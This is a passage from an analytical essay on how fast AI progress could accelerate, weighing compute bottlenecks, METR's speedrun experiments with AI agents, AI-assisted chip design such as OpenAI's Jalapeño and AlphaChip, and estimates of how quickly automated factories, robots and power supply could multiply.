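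### Replies to the bottleneck argument

Epoch researchers argue that computing hardware would bottleneck software progress, citing American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. A similar value in AI research, they argue, would stop a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. In a reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson calculates that an elasticity of about 0.7 would limit software progress to about six times its present pace, and that economists' estimates as a whole imply limits between 2 and 100 times.

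Davidson thinks the lower limits are implausible. If the limit were six, trillions of perfectly intelligent researchers arriving today could not make software improve seven times faster. After talking to AI researchers about what such a workforce could do, he doubts any limit below ten and is sceptical of any below 30. This is informed guesswork, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low limit. He has a stronger objection to the economic studies, which typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas full automation would change it by several orders of magnitude.

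He also argues that researchers differ from factory workers because better researchers choose better experiments. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and the median answer was six times. Estimates based on the number of workers leave this effect out. There is some evidence that AI is getting better at choosing experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its models' decisions during AI research with those of human researchers. Its Mythos Preview model beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models Anthropic released in 2025. However, Anthropic was evaluating its own model, and choosing a good next step is easier than planning a research programme.

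Another reply is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* points out that past improvements have made both experiments and training runs more efficient. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the largest scale matter, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson responds that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments, which they already do to some extent. He adds that the largest training runs have grown so much faster than the world's supply of AI compute that the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments now than it could ten years ago. If those experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, and it apparently has not.

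That second response is good evidence that software progress doesn't strictly require full-size experiments, but weaker evidence that it would continue on fixed compute. The largest training runs grew enormously during the same ten years, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, that growth produced part of the software progress Davidson counts.

Finally, Davidson argues that AI can improve in many ways, including better tools, better data and better small experiments, and that only one of them has to avoid the hardware bottleneck. The standard formula instead assumes that a shortage of one input holds back everything. But a way of improving AI that needs few chips also has to produce large gains, and some of those that need the fewest, such as giving an existing model better tools, may run out early.

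Forethought concludes that σ probably lies between 0.83 and 1. Davidson expects the exact value within this range to matter little until the workforce has grown by several orders of magnitude. The table above suggests that it matters somewhat sooner, since a workforce 1,000 times larger speeds up research 32-fold if σ is 1 and tenfold if σ is 0.83. Even a tenfold speedup would fit ten years of progress into one. Davidson tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

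### Progress on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun is the closest thing to a public test of software progress on fixed hardware. Contestants race to train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until it predicts text with a set accuracy. They can change almost anything about the training method. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

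A fixed set of chips can therefore support a great deal of progress, but much of that progress relied on ideas from elsewhere. In April, METR (2026) sorted the speedrun records by the origin of their main idea. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries produced a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work another 3-fold, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6-fold. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup. The contestants were partly catching up with other people's research, some of which presumably used far more compute.

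The later records are more informative because more of them contain original ideas. In July, METR (2026) estimated the human labour behind them by interviewing two leading contributors and having an AI model judge the effort each record took. From January 2025, the contributors cut the training time by a further 57%. Each 1% of extra speed took about 16 hours of work, which gives the $2,500 mentioned earlier at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. The hours needed per 1% did not rise noticeably even as the program became about twice as fast. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of hours worked are rough.

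These contributors did not need much compute either. METR interviewed two of them, who had set 25 records between them and had each spent only about $3,000–4,000 on chips. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

This is encouraging for a software loop on fixed chips, but the model has only 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with more than 100 billion in some large models. By 2026 a run took under two minutes, and compute is unlikely to be scarce when tests need so little of it. The speedrun would be better evidence if its discoveries also worked in large models, and at least one does. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, first appeared in the third record, and developers later used it in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. However, METR warns that tricks that help only at small scale probably will not transfer.

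### What AI agents have achieved

In the July study, METR also tested six AI models as independent researchers. Each started from the 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds, and could use 32 H100 chips to run experiments in parallel. METR allowed up to $10,000 per run over five days for the AI and its experiments. It then repeated the promising results many times to separate real gains from random variation.

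GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 1%. METR summarises each run by its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which human labour would have bought the same improvement. Above that budget, people are better value. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, compared with roughly $250,000 of human labour over the speedrun's history. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If each 1% speedup cost $10,000 of human labour, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would rise from $3,300 to $14,400. If it cost $1,000, the horizon would fall to $120.

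Experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this to the agents having constant access to plenty of chips and probably wasting much of that computing power, rather than to a compute bottleneck. A better setup would produce the same gains for less money, but METR thinks it is unlikely to produce larger ones. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small changes to the same few settings. The volunteer who maintains the speedrun called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", although he praised a few of them. Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw similar results on another version of the speedrun. Over about 10,000 runs, its agents searched through settings and combined known methods well, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving.

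These agents ran short of ideas before they ran short of chips. That suggests the software loop is not yet strong, but it is little evidence of what would limit a workforce of excellent AI researchers. Newer models might do better. The AI news site The Decoder (2026) notes that METR did not test Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring unfamiliar environments without instructions. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. The agents METR studied also worked alone, and people and AI working together might do better than either would alone.

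The study could not have measured σ, because each agent's budget covered both thinking and experiments, and a larger budget allowed more of both. To measure how well research labour replaces experiments, the study would have had to hold the chips fixed and vary the labour.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much software progress they make. They also propose scaling experiments to measure how often the algorithms that perform best in small training runs also perform best in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising the amount of labour as well, using AI systems as the researchers to make this affordable. An experiment that combined all three ideas would come closest to showing whether software progress stalls without more hardware.

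A laboratory could give several groups of AI researchers the same problem and the same number of days. Some groups would have a thousand times as many researchers as others, and among groups of the same size, some would have many more chips. The sizes have to differ that much because with only ten times as many researchers, the predicted speedup is 3.2 if σ is 1 and 2.8 if σ is 0.83, which would be hard to tell apart. With a thousand times as many, the predictions are 32 and 10.

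If a huge workforce failed to make faster progress, the cause could be a shortage of chips or Trammell's limit on parallel research. The groups with extra chips would help to distinguish between these explanations. If a large group sped up sharply when it received more chips, a shortage of chips had been holding it back. If it did not, the problem was probably the difficulty of dividing up the work or a shortage of good ideas.

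The laboratory would then retrain the winning algorithms at several larger scales. If the ranking from small runs held up, researchers could do most of their work with small experiments, and a fixed stock of chips could run far more of these experiments as software improved. If the ranking kept changing, each new generation would need large tests, and the software loop would depend on the supply of chips.

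The last of these tests would be a full-size training run, and Ho and Whitfill point out that only a few organisations have enough compute for one. The result would also apply only to researchers about as good as the AI taking part, so a laboratory would need to repeat the experiment as its models improved. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting with a much cheaper survey that asks research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

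## AI that designs better chips

If software research runs short of computing power, better chips would relieve the shortage. Designing a chip is mostly computer work, so AI can speed it up much as it speeds up programming. A factory then has to make the chip. The cycle time of the chip-technology loop depends on how the time from idea to installed chip is split between design and manufacturing.

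### From specification to installed chip

Engineers start a chip project by specifying what the chip must do and planning its main parts, which is called the architecture. They write the chip's logic in a special programming language, test it in simulation and turn it into a layout that fixes the position of every component and wire. They then send the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes samples, which the engineers test, and they often revise the design before volume production.

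*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) says that bringing a leading-edge chip design to market takes 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million, even with hundreds of engineers. Verification, or checking that the chip will behave correctly, often accounts for more than half of the spending. A software company can fix a bug with an update, but fixing a chip can require another tape-out, which can cost tens of millions of dollars. Verification needs slow simulations, so adding AI engineers would not shorten it in proportion.

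Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, shows how long each stage can take. It is an inference chip, which runs trained models rather than training new ones. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design with help from Broadcom, an established chip company. The dates below come from OpenAI and from *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The dates for the start of design and the arrival of samples are inferred from the durations these sources give, and the last column is a judgement.

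| Stage | Approximate dates | Length | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and early planning | Mid-2024 to February 2025 | 7 months | Some of the planning |
| Design, verification and layout | February to November 2025 | 9 months | Most of it, except long simulations |
| Making and packaging samples | November 2025 to May 2026 | 6 months | Little |
| Testing, revision and software | May 2026 to the end of the year | 7 months | Software and fault-finding |
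| Volume production and installation | 2027, mostly late in the year | 12 months | Little |

OpenAI's chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which the company believes is the fastest development of any advanced chip of this kind (OpenAI, 2026). Shan and colleagues count about 16 months because they start from the first hiring. Both counts end before the factory has made any chips. OpenAI plans to begin using the chip by the end of 2026, about 22 months after design began. That total is within the normal range that Krishna and colleagues give.

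If AI had done the nine months of design instantly, the chip would still have needed 13 months from tape-out to first use, so the whole cycle would have been only about 1.7 times faster. Nvidia's latest AI chip, Rubin, had a similar delay of ten months between tape-out in October 2025 and first shipments to customers around August 2026.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over its evidence

Google's AlphaChip automates part of the layout stage by deciding where to put a chip's large blocks, such as its memory. It places them one at a time on a grid, receives a score based on estimated wire length and crowding, and learns which arrangements score well. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, its developers reported that it produced layouts as good as human ones or better in less than six hours. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one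 version of its TPU, the company's own AI chip, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that.

Other researchers tested the method in 2023 and found that simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that searches by making random changes, did better. Goldie and colleagues, who developed AlphaChip, replied that the test was unfair because the critics had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip practises on other chip blocks. They said the critics had also used far less computing power, stopped training too early and chosen older types of chip. They add that *Nature* investigated the criticisms and upheld the paper.

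Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) answered these objections in a later revision, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They used Google's pre-trained model, more computing power, newer types of chip and twice the suggested amount of training. On a test design that Google had published, simulated annealing produced a layout with 14% less wiring than AlphaChip's. It took 11 hours without graphics chips, while AlphaChip took 55 hours with eight. A commercial tool produced a layout with 21% less wiring than AlphaChip's in about a minute.

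AlphaChip beat annealing on one large design, MemPool Group, when judged by the score it is trained to improve. But that score was a poor guide to the quality of the finished layout and had almost no correlation with whether signals would arrive on time. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published independent reproduction of the original results.

The critics have the better public evidence, because they released their test designs and code. But their tests did not include Google's TPU blocks, where AlphaChip may work better. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind comparison inside Google in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, not counting ties. They say software licences prevent them from publishing the details. Google's use of the layouts shows they were good enough for a valuable product, but not that other methods would have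 done worse. Two of AlphaChip's developers also now have a commercial interest in the question, because they founded Ricursive Intelligence (2026), an AI chip-design company that investors valued at $4 billion in January.

Whichever side of this dispute is right, AlphaChip would not change the cycle time much, because it does only one step of chip design. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology* (2024) that Google used it for a limited set of blocks and that people still did most of the work.

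AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, made a similarly narrow contribution. It uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select the best ones. It proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily, and Google adopted the change for a forthcoming TPU that people had otherwise designed.

### Chip projects in 2026

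The Jalapeño chip is stronger evidence, because AI contributed to several steps and the chip exists. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports OpenAI's figures for individual circuits. AI-assisted versions improved on human designs by 56% for one type of multiplier, 21% for a block that multiplies and adds, and 10% for an accumulator, which keeps running totals. AI also reduced the area of the chip's matrix units by 10%. People were still responsible for the architecture.

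The time AI saved is harder to establish, because nobody built the same chip without it. OpenAI said in June that its models had accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process". Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI is speeding up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very good team. Broadcom's experience presumably also helped.

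AI's contribution is easier to see in the software written for the finished chip. *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers and AI took two months to get three more models running well on Jalapeño. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code written by human experts. Shan and colleagues saw the chip's output more than double at some settings in less than two weeks. So once a chip exists, some of its improvement happens as fast as people and AI can improve its software.

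Other projects give AI much more of the design work, but have not produced a chip. Krishna and colleagues at the start-up Verkor gave an AI agent a 219-word specification for a simple processor. In 12 hours it wrote the logic, tested it and produced a complete layout. The processor would perform about as well as a cheap Intel chip from 2011, and its layout is a square 0.07 millimetres wide. A follow-up, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), describes an agent that designed an AI accelerator in 80 hours. The paper acknowledges that the first agent reasoned poorly about architecture and needed very precise instructions. Some people in the industry suspected that the underlying models' training data included similar processor designs.

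Another start-up, Architect Labs, says its AI took less than two weeks to design an accelerator called Redwood from a specification by two human architects. Tom's Hardware points out that Redwood has not reached tape-out. It runs on a reprogrammable chip, and its claimed advantage over an Nvidia product is a projection. These projects suggest that AI could greatly shorten the design stage, at least for simple chips. They provide little evidence on whether AI can make a large, competitive chip reliable enough for mass production.

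### Chip design and chip research

None of these systems has automated all of chip research. The chip-technology loop also includes the manufacturing research at TSMC and ASML, which produced advances that Jalapeño's designers could use without having to make them themselves. An AI that designed every new chip perfectly but could not improve the manufacturing process would eventually run out of ways to improve chips by rearranging the same transistors.

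Research on manufacturing will probably be harder to automate than chip design. A design agent can test a chip's logic in a simulator, whereas a new material or printing method needs physical experiments. Forethought adds that experienced manufacturing researchers pass much of their knowledge directly to apprentices, outside AI companies, so developers have less data for training AI to do the work. The chip-technology loop may therefore start with fast automated design while its most important research still moves at human speed.

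### Why the historical returns are high

The returns to hardware research have been much larger than most estimates of the returns to software research. Forethought reports that each doubling of research inputs has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, a figure based on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the equivalent figure for AI software are between 1.2 and 1.9.

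A return of five is consistent with the 18-fold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research mentioned earlier, because both numbers describe the same history. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times. Research effort grew about 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, and dividing 21 by 4.2 gives 5. New ideas became harder to find, but the effort they required grew far more slowly than the chips improved. With an *r* of 5, researchers need only about 15% more input after each doubling to keep the same pace.

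Much of this success came from making transistors smaller. Engineers could fit more of them on the same piece of silicon, and for decades each transistor also became cheaper and faster and used less power. An advance in printing smaller features could improve every type of chip that used it.

The figure of five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of research inputs counts laboratory equipment and experimental production as well as researchers, but AI would supply only the thinking. If thinking has a weight of one half in hardware research, the other inputs stay fixed, and the elasticity of substitution is 1, doubling the thinking brings 2.5 doublings of computing power per dollar. The return stays above 1 as long as thinking has a weight of more than a fifth. With an elasticity below 1, the return would eventually be lower.

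Computing power per dollar has improved through smaller transistors, better architectures and cheaper manufacturing. Costs probably fell partly because manufacturers produced chips in larger volumes, which AI researchers could not reproduce through research alone.

Future returns will probably be lower as chips approach physical limits. Forethought estimates that the current type of chip technology can improve about another 100-fold. At the historical rate, that would take only a 2.5-fold increase in cumulative research inputs, so either returns will soon fall or researchers will have to move to a different technology. Forethought thinks a different technology might allow a further 10,000-fold improvement, and still expects each doubling of thinking to more than double computing power per dollar. That is plausible, but the historical rate is weak evidence about technologies that nobody has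 developed yet.

### New designs in existing factories

Chips like OpenAI's Jalapeño don't fit the usual contrast between fast software and slow factories, because they are new hardware that doesn't need a new factory. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* reports that TSMC makes the chip with its 3-nanometre process, which was already in use. Instead of waiting years for a factory, OpenAI waited about six months for samples, and first use was planned for seven months after that.

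Each new chip made in an existing factory takes up capacity that could have made another chip, so the benefit is the difference between the two, not the whole output of the new one. Shan and colleagues report that the revised Jalapeño has a peak speed of 13.4 quadrillion calculations a second, compared with 17.5 quadrillion for a Rubin die of similar size made with the same process. If factory capacity were the only constraint, Jalapeño might add little or nothing. But Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI's main constraint is electricity for its data centres, and on their figures Jalapeño produces more output than Rubin from the same power.

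A better chip design also spreads more slowly than better software. Suppose the world has two million AI chips and its factories make another million each year. A software advance that doubles efficiency can double the work done by all existing chips almost at once. If the factories instead switch to a design that is twice as fast, after a year the world has the equivalent of four million old chips, compared with three million under the old design. The gain is 33% after one year and 50% after two.

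Companies can shorten the wait between new chips by working on several at once. OpenAI says its second-generation chip is well into development and work on its third has begun, although the first is not yet in regular use. If each chip takes two years and a new project starts every year, a better chip arrives every year. But the feedback still takes two years, because a chip cannot run AI researchers until it is made and installed. The AI models that helped design Jalapeño, for example, ran on Nvidia's chips.

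## How fast factories, robots and power supply can multiply

New designs get more out of existing chip factories, but making and running many times more chips also takes more factories, machines, data centres and electricity. Customers now wait years for some of these. Part of the delay is physical, such as the time concrete takes to harden. The rest comes from permits, worker shortages and demand that exceeds supply. AI could shorten some of these delays much more than others.

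### Where the waiting time goes

In June 2026 C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, called that year's growth in demand "insane" and said that customers wanted more chips than the company could supply. TSMC is speeding up its expansion to avoid becoming a bottleneck, Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*. Techzine's *TSMC expects AI chip shortage to persist for years* puts TSMC's capital spending at close to $56 billion. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026) reports that by September TSMC was building 13 factories in Taiwan and five or six abroad, and that its forecast of equipment needs had nearly doubled within six months.

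All this spending has not ended the shortage, which Wei expects to last for years. But a long shortage is poor evidence that factories take long to build, because a queue also grows when demand rises faster than output. Customers wait years for power transformers because of such a backlog. Suppose a company makes 100 transformers a year and has orders for 300. A new customer waits three years, even if each transformer takes only three months to make. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, gives three months as the actual manufacturing time in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series on how fast an automated economy could grow.

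The table combines Binder's figures with Forethought's rough estimate for chip factories. The last column is partly a judgement.

| Item | Time at present | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary large factory | 1–2 years | Construction labour, permits, order of work |
| Chip factory | Years | The same, plus equipment and commissioning |
| Specialised machinery | Sometimes over a year | Suppliers' capacity and assembly time |
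| Power transformer | 3 months to make, years to arrive | Demand |
| Advanced chip in an existing factory | 90 days | A long sequence of processing steps |
| Precast concrete | 2 weeks to cure | Chemistry |

ASML's lithography machines are presumably at the slow end of the range for specialised machinery, since no other company makes the most advanced kind. Suppliers like ASML also have to expand before they can deliver more, and one that planned for TSMC's old forecast cannot double its output in six months. Thubron reports in *TSMC CEO says it will be "a long time" before they can* that the shortage now extends to equipment, electricity and chip packaging. Memory chips are also scarce, and their prices have risen sharply. AI chips need memory, so doubling the output of processors alone would not double the supply of usable AI hardware.

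Data centres can go up faster than the power lines that serve them. In 2024, the AI developer xAI took 122 days, by its own account, to build the first stage of Colossus, its data centre in Memphis. It started with an empty factory building and ran gas turbines on the site because the local grid could not yet supply enough electricity. This avoided the usual waits for a new building and a grid connection, but only because other companies had already made the chips and turbines.

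Permits and labour shortages also cause delays. TSMC had hoped to put 30% of its most advanced capacity in the United States, but Wei said that slow environmental permits and a lack of workers were making this difficult. Capable robots would relieve the labour shortage, but permits could take as long as before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an example from medicine. In 2020, a key American meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because of a rule requiring 15 days' public notice, which better technology would not shorten.

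### How far the physical steps can shrink

Some builders have worked much faster than usual. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. In the Second World War, American shipyards took about eight months to build the first Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel. By 1943 they averaged about six weeks per ship, while prefabricating sections and repeating one design. Both cases suggest that large construction projects don't have to take several years.

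Chip factories take much longer than either project to bring into use after the builders leave. Engineers have to install and adjust the machines, then find out why some chips come out defective. The yield of working chips rises slowly because the engineers are still learning, although Binder counts this among the limits that physics sets. Better engineers should therefore need fewer attempts. But a full test of a change currently takes about 90 days, the time a wafer (the silicon disc that carries the chips) spends in the factory. Four such tests in a row take about a year, however many engineers study the results.

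Other steps leave less room for improvement. Furnace linings have to cure, and refining copper with electricity takes about a week because the stronger current needed to speed it up makes the metal grow in branching spikes. With more money and labour, companies can build more furnaces and refineries, but they can't shorten these steps by much. But these steps take only days or weeks, so they explain little of a wait that lasts years.

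Binder thinks that robot crews working around the clock could put up industrial buildings in three to six months. The average delay between a material's delivery and the building's completion would be about half as long, because the last materials arrive just before the building is finished. He also assumes that AI could make most manufacturing processes, and the commissioning of new plants, about three times faster, which would cut an advanced chip's time in the factory from 90 days to 30. The construction times have precedents, at least for simpler factories. The threefold speedup is a modelling assumption, and it is doubtful for chips because engineers already have strong commercial reasons to make them faster.

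### Production that copies itself

Even if each factory takes as long to build as before, production can grow very quickly if factories and robots make more factories and robots. Today, a shortage of workers prevents this. A country could devote most of its output to new machines, but it would soon have nobody to operate them. If robots did the work, the number of operators could grow along with the number of machines. For comparison, Hanson puts the doubling time of the industrial economy at about 15 years in his Overcoming Bias post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*.

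The doubling time then depends on how much capital (buildings, machines and robots) it takes to produce a unit of output each year:

$$D = \frac{\ln 2}{s/k - \delta}$$

Here *k* is the value of the capital divided by the value of its annual output, *s* is the share of output that is reinvested, and δ is the share of the capital that wears out each year. For example, suppose a complex of mines, power stations, factories and robots is worth $100 million. It produces $80 million worth of the same things a year, so *k* is 1.25, and $5 million of that replaces worn-out equipment, so δ is 0.05. If the owners reinvest all the output, the complex doubles in about 11 months. Doubling would take nearly 2.5 years if *k* were 3, and about two years if *k* stayed at 1.25 but the owners reinvested only half of the output.

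This formula assumes that new equipment starts work immediately. Binder adds a delay:

$$g = a\,e^{-gT}$$

where *g* is the growth rate, *a* is what the rate would be without a delay, and *T* is the delay in years. Growth is slower because the equipment arriving today came from a smaller complex, as it was *T* years ago. The table applies this equation to the imaginary complex, and to another that produces ten times as much net new equipment from the same capital.

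| Delay before equipment starts work | Doubling time, original complex | Doubling time, tenfold productivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | 1.1 months |
| 3 months | 13 months | 2.5 months |
| 1 year | 18 months | 5.3 months |
| 2 years | 23 months | 8.3 months |

The original complex can double in less than two years even with a two-year construction delay, because many projects can be under way at once. But the more productive complex gains much less from its extra productivity when construction is slow. With a one-year delay, a tenfold improvement makes doubling only a little over three times faster. Construction time would therefore matter little at first and become a serious limit as the machines improved.

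### Estimates for a whole economy

Binder replaces the imaginary complex with American data from 2017, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others and how much equipment it uses. He uses them to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself without people. He assumes that production methods stay the same but factories run around the clock, as they do in wartime. With robots and computers replacing all labour, the economy doubles in 0.88 years. Allowing for construction delays and more expensive mining and fuel raises the doubling time to 1.2 years. In a version where people consume part of the output, it is about 2.2 years.

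Robots are a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock all year in place of people earning $30 an hour does about $260,000 worth of work, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. That calculation uses today's wages, which abundant robots would push down. It explains why companies would rush to buy the first capable robots, but it doesn't measure how fast robots could copy themselves. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) says in a later summary that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computers would not affect growth significantly. Binder's earlier figures suggest otherwise, since the doubling time rises from 0.88 to 1.5 years, though growth would still be extremely fast by historical standards.

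Changing production methods could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, even without new technology. An automated economy needs no offices, and it can use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles in a year. If robot labour were cheap, it could also go back to older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which used more workers but less machinery for each ton of steel. These gains are less certain than the one-year estimate because Binder took his limits on how cheaply each type of equipment could be built from the AI model Claude, and no measurements support them.

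All these figures describe an economy already made up mainly of industries that copy themselves. The present economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them, so the first doubling would take longer. Binder models this initial period by assuming that the existing economy invests a fixed share of its output in the automated sector every year. Suppose that sector can double every year and needs capital worth three years of today's output to match that output. Total output would then double after about 4.4 years if the existing economy invested 10% of its output a year, or about 3.5 years if it invested 20%. Doubling the investment share shortens the time by only about 11 months because most of the growth comes from the automated sector's own reinvestment.

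Electricity supply would be among the slower parts to expand. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity output doubles in about four years and again in the next two. Expansion would be harder with solar panels instead of fossil fuels, since with present methods a solar power sector takes about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own capital.

Binder thinks it is physically possible for power supply to grow much faster. He describes solar panels made of thin plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground and replace after a year. In about ten days, the system could generate as much energy as it took to make, including its batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. When the factories and their construction delays are included, the power supply could double in about 16 days. The design exists only on paper, and it depends on a type of solar cell that no one yet makes at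 scale and a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. The minerals needed would also eventually run short.

The greatest uncertainty for AI is whether chips and robots could multiply as quickly as steel and electricity. Binder accepts that chips and robots might be slower, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. An economy could double its steel output every year while its stock of AI chips grew much more slowly, and only the chips would directly speed up AI research.

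### Forethought's three stages

The calculations above leave out what happens before the robots arrive and how technology might improve afterwards. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), an essay for Forethought, covers both and divides the expansion of physical production into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Workers would become about twice as productive, about twice as many people would do physical jobs once AI had taken over office work, and better organisation would multiply output by a further factor of about three. The number of people available to direct limits this growth.

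The tenfold figure seems high. Twice as many workers cannot produce twice as much if they share the same machines, and making more machines takes time. Many factories could run extra shifts, but chip factories already run day and night, so the gain would probably be smallest in chip production, which matters most for AI. A former office worker getting expert advice through a headset might quickly learn to lay cables, but would still have to wait for electrical transformers.

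In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and the whole system of robots and factories copies itself about once a year with current technology. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to speed up as production grows, following Wright's law, which says that costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. If, for example, the first doubling took a year and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings would take about 4.5 years instead of ten. The pattern cannot continue forever, and construction delays and processes such as curing and refining would probably end it early.

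The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things with atomic precision. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and William MacAskill, includes an argument that physical production could double every week.

A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's work showed an industrial explosion is possible but gave very little indication of how likely it is. That is a fair description of the input-output calculation, which gives the highest growth rate an automated economy could sustain. Whether anyone would build that economy depends on politics and on whether robots become good enough.

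Binder replies that companies and governments would have strong reasons to build it. If one state bans the robots, another can allow them and collect the profits. This argument is persuasive for car factories but less so for advanced chips, at least at first, because a permissive country would still need machines from ASML and materials from many other places. Governments that control those supplies could slow it down. Binder also argues that slow adoption would only delay the explosion, and that a few years matter little when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But a few years matter a good deal for takeoff speed, because a software loop could complete many cycles during a three-year delay.

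### Living things and atomically precise manufacturing

Arguments for doubling times much shorter than a year often start from biology. Some algae and bacteria double every couple of hours in good conditions. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* points out that fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days. He imagines growing huge numbers of small fly-like creatures, merging them into large biological robots, and using those to build ordinary mines and factories.

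These examples show that complicated physical systems can copy themselves in hours or days, so no law of nature requires replication to take as long as building a factory. They are less useful as a guide to industry. Algae cannot generate electricity, form large rigid structures or send energy over long distances, and Binder concludes that nothing like them could power a real economy. Fruit flies eat food that other organisms have made. They would multiply more slowly if they had to produce that food themselves before each doubling, as an automated economy would have to produce its own electricity and steel.

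Living things multiply quickly partly because they are small. A reader of Binder's series, who had made his own estimate for a self-copying machine shop, argues that most industrial processes run about *N* times faster in a factory *N* times smaller, because parts travel shorter distances. Shrinking everything fivefold cut his estimated doubling time to about five weeks. The small factories could multiply first and then build full-sized ones. He found exceptions, including ovens and electric motors. Chip-making would probably be another, because chip features are already so small that a smaller factory wouldn't make them easier to print.

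Atomically precise manufacturing would take this shrinking to its limit. In books such as *Nanosystems*, Drexler proposed molecular machines that would build large objects by putting atoms or molecules in chosen positions. Cells do something similar when they assemble proteins. But they make a limited set of biological materials, and this does not show that people could build a programmable machine that makes computer chips, or copies of itself, on demand.

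Binder leaves the technology out of his main estimates because he considers it speculative, but he argues that it would still face ordinary physical limits. Batteries made by molecular machines could not store more energy than their chemical bonds allow, and moving power across a country would still take a large mass of metal. An economy that relied on storage and long power lines would therefore need weeks to double its energy supply, however precisely it made the parts. Binder cannot rule out a doubling time of several days if each small area could use its own solar power on the spot.

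Doubling times also exclude the time needed to invent the machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up research least in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Good simulations might replace many of the experiments needed to develop molecular manufacturing, but no one knows how many. If the first working system took ten years to develop, its ability to double every week would not speed up AI progress during those years.

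## How partial automation of many sectors adds up

The fastest estimates of industrial growth assume that robots and computers do all the work. Before they can, AI will probably do most of the work in some fields and very little in others. For example, it might do nearly all of an AI company's software research but only 5% of the work in chip research and in the rest of the economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) calculate how much partial automation would make growth explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. In their model, output then reaches infinity on a definite date, which economists call a singularity.

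### Two channels of feedback

The model has four sectors: research on AI software, research on computing hardware, research in all other fields, and the production of goods and services. People and AI workers share the tasks in each one. The AI workforce grows when companies buy more chips, when chips improve, and when better software lets each chip run more AI workers.

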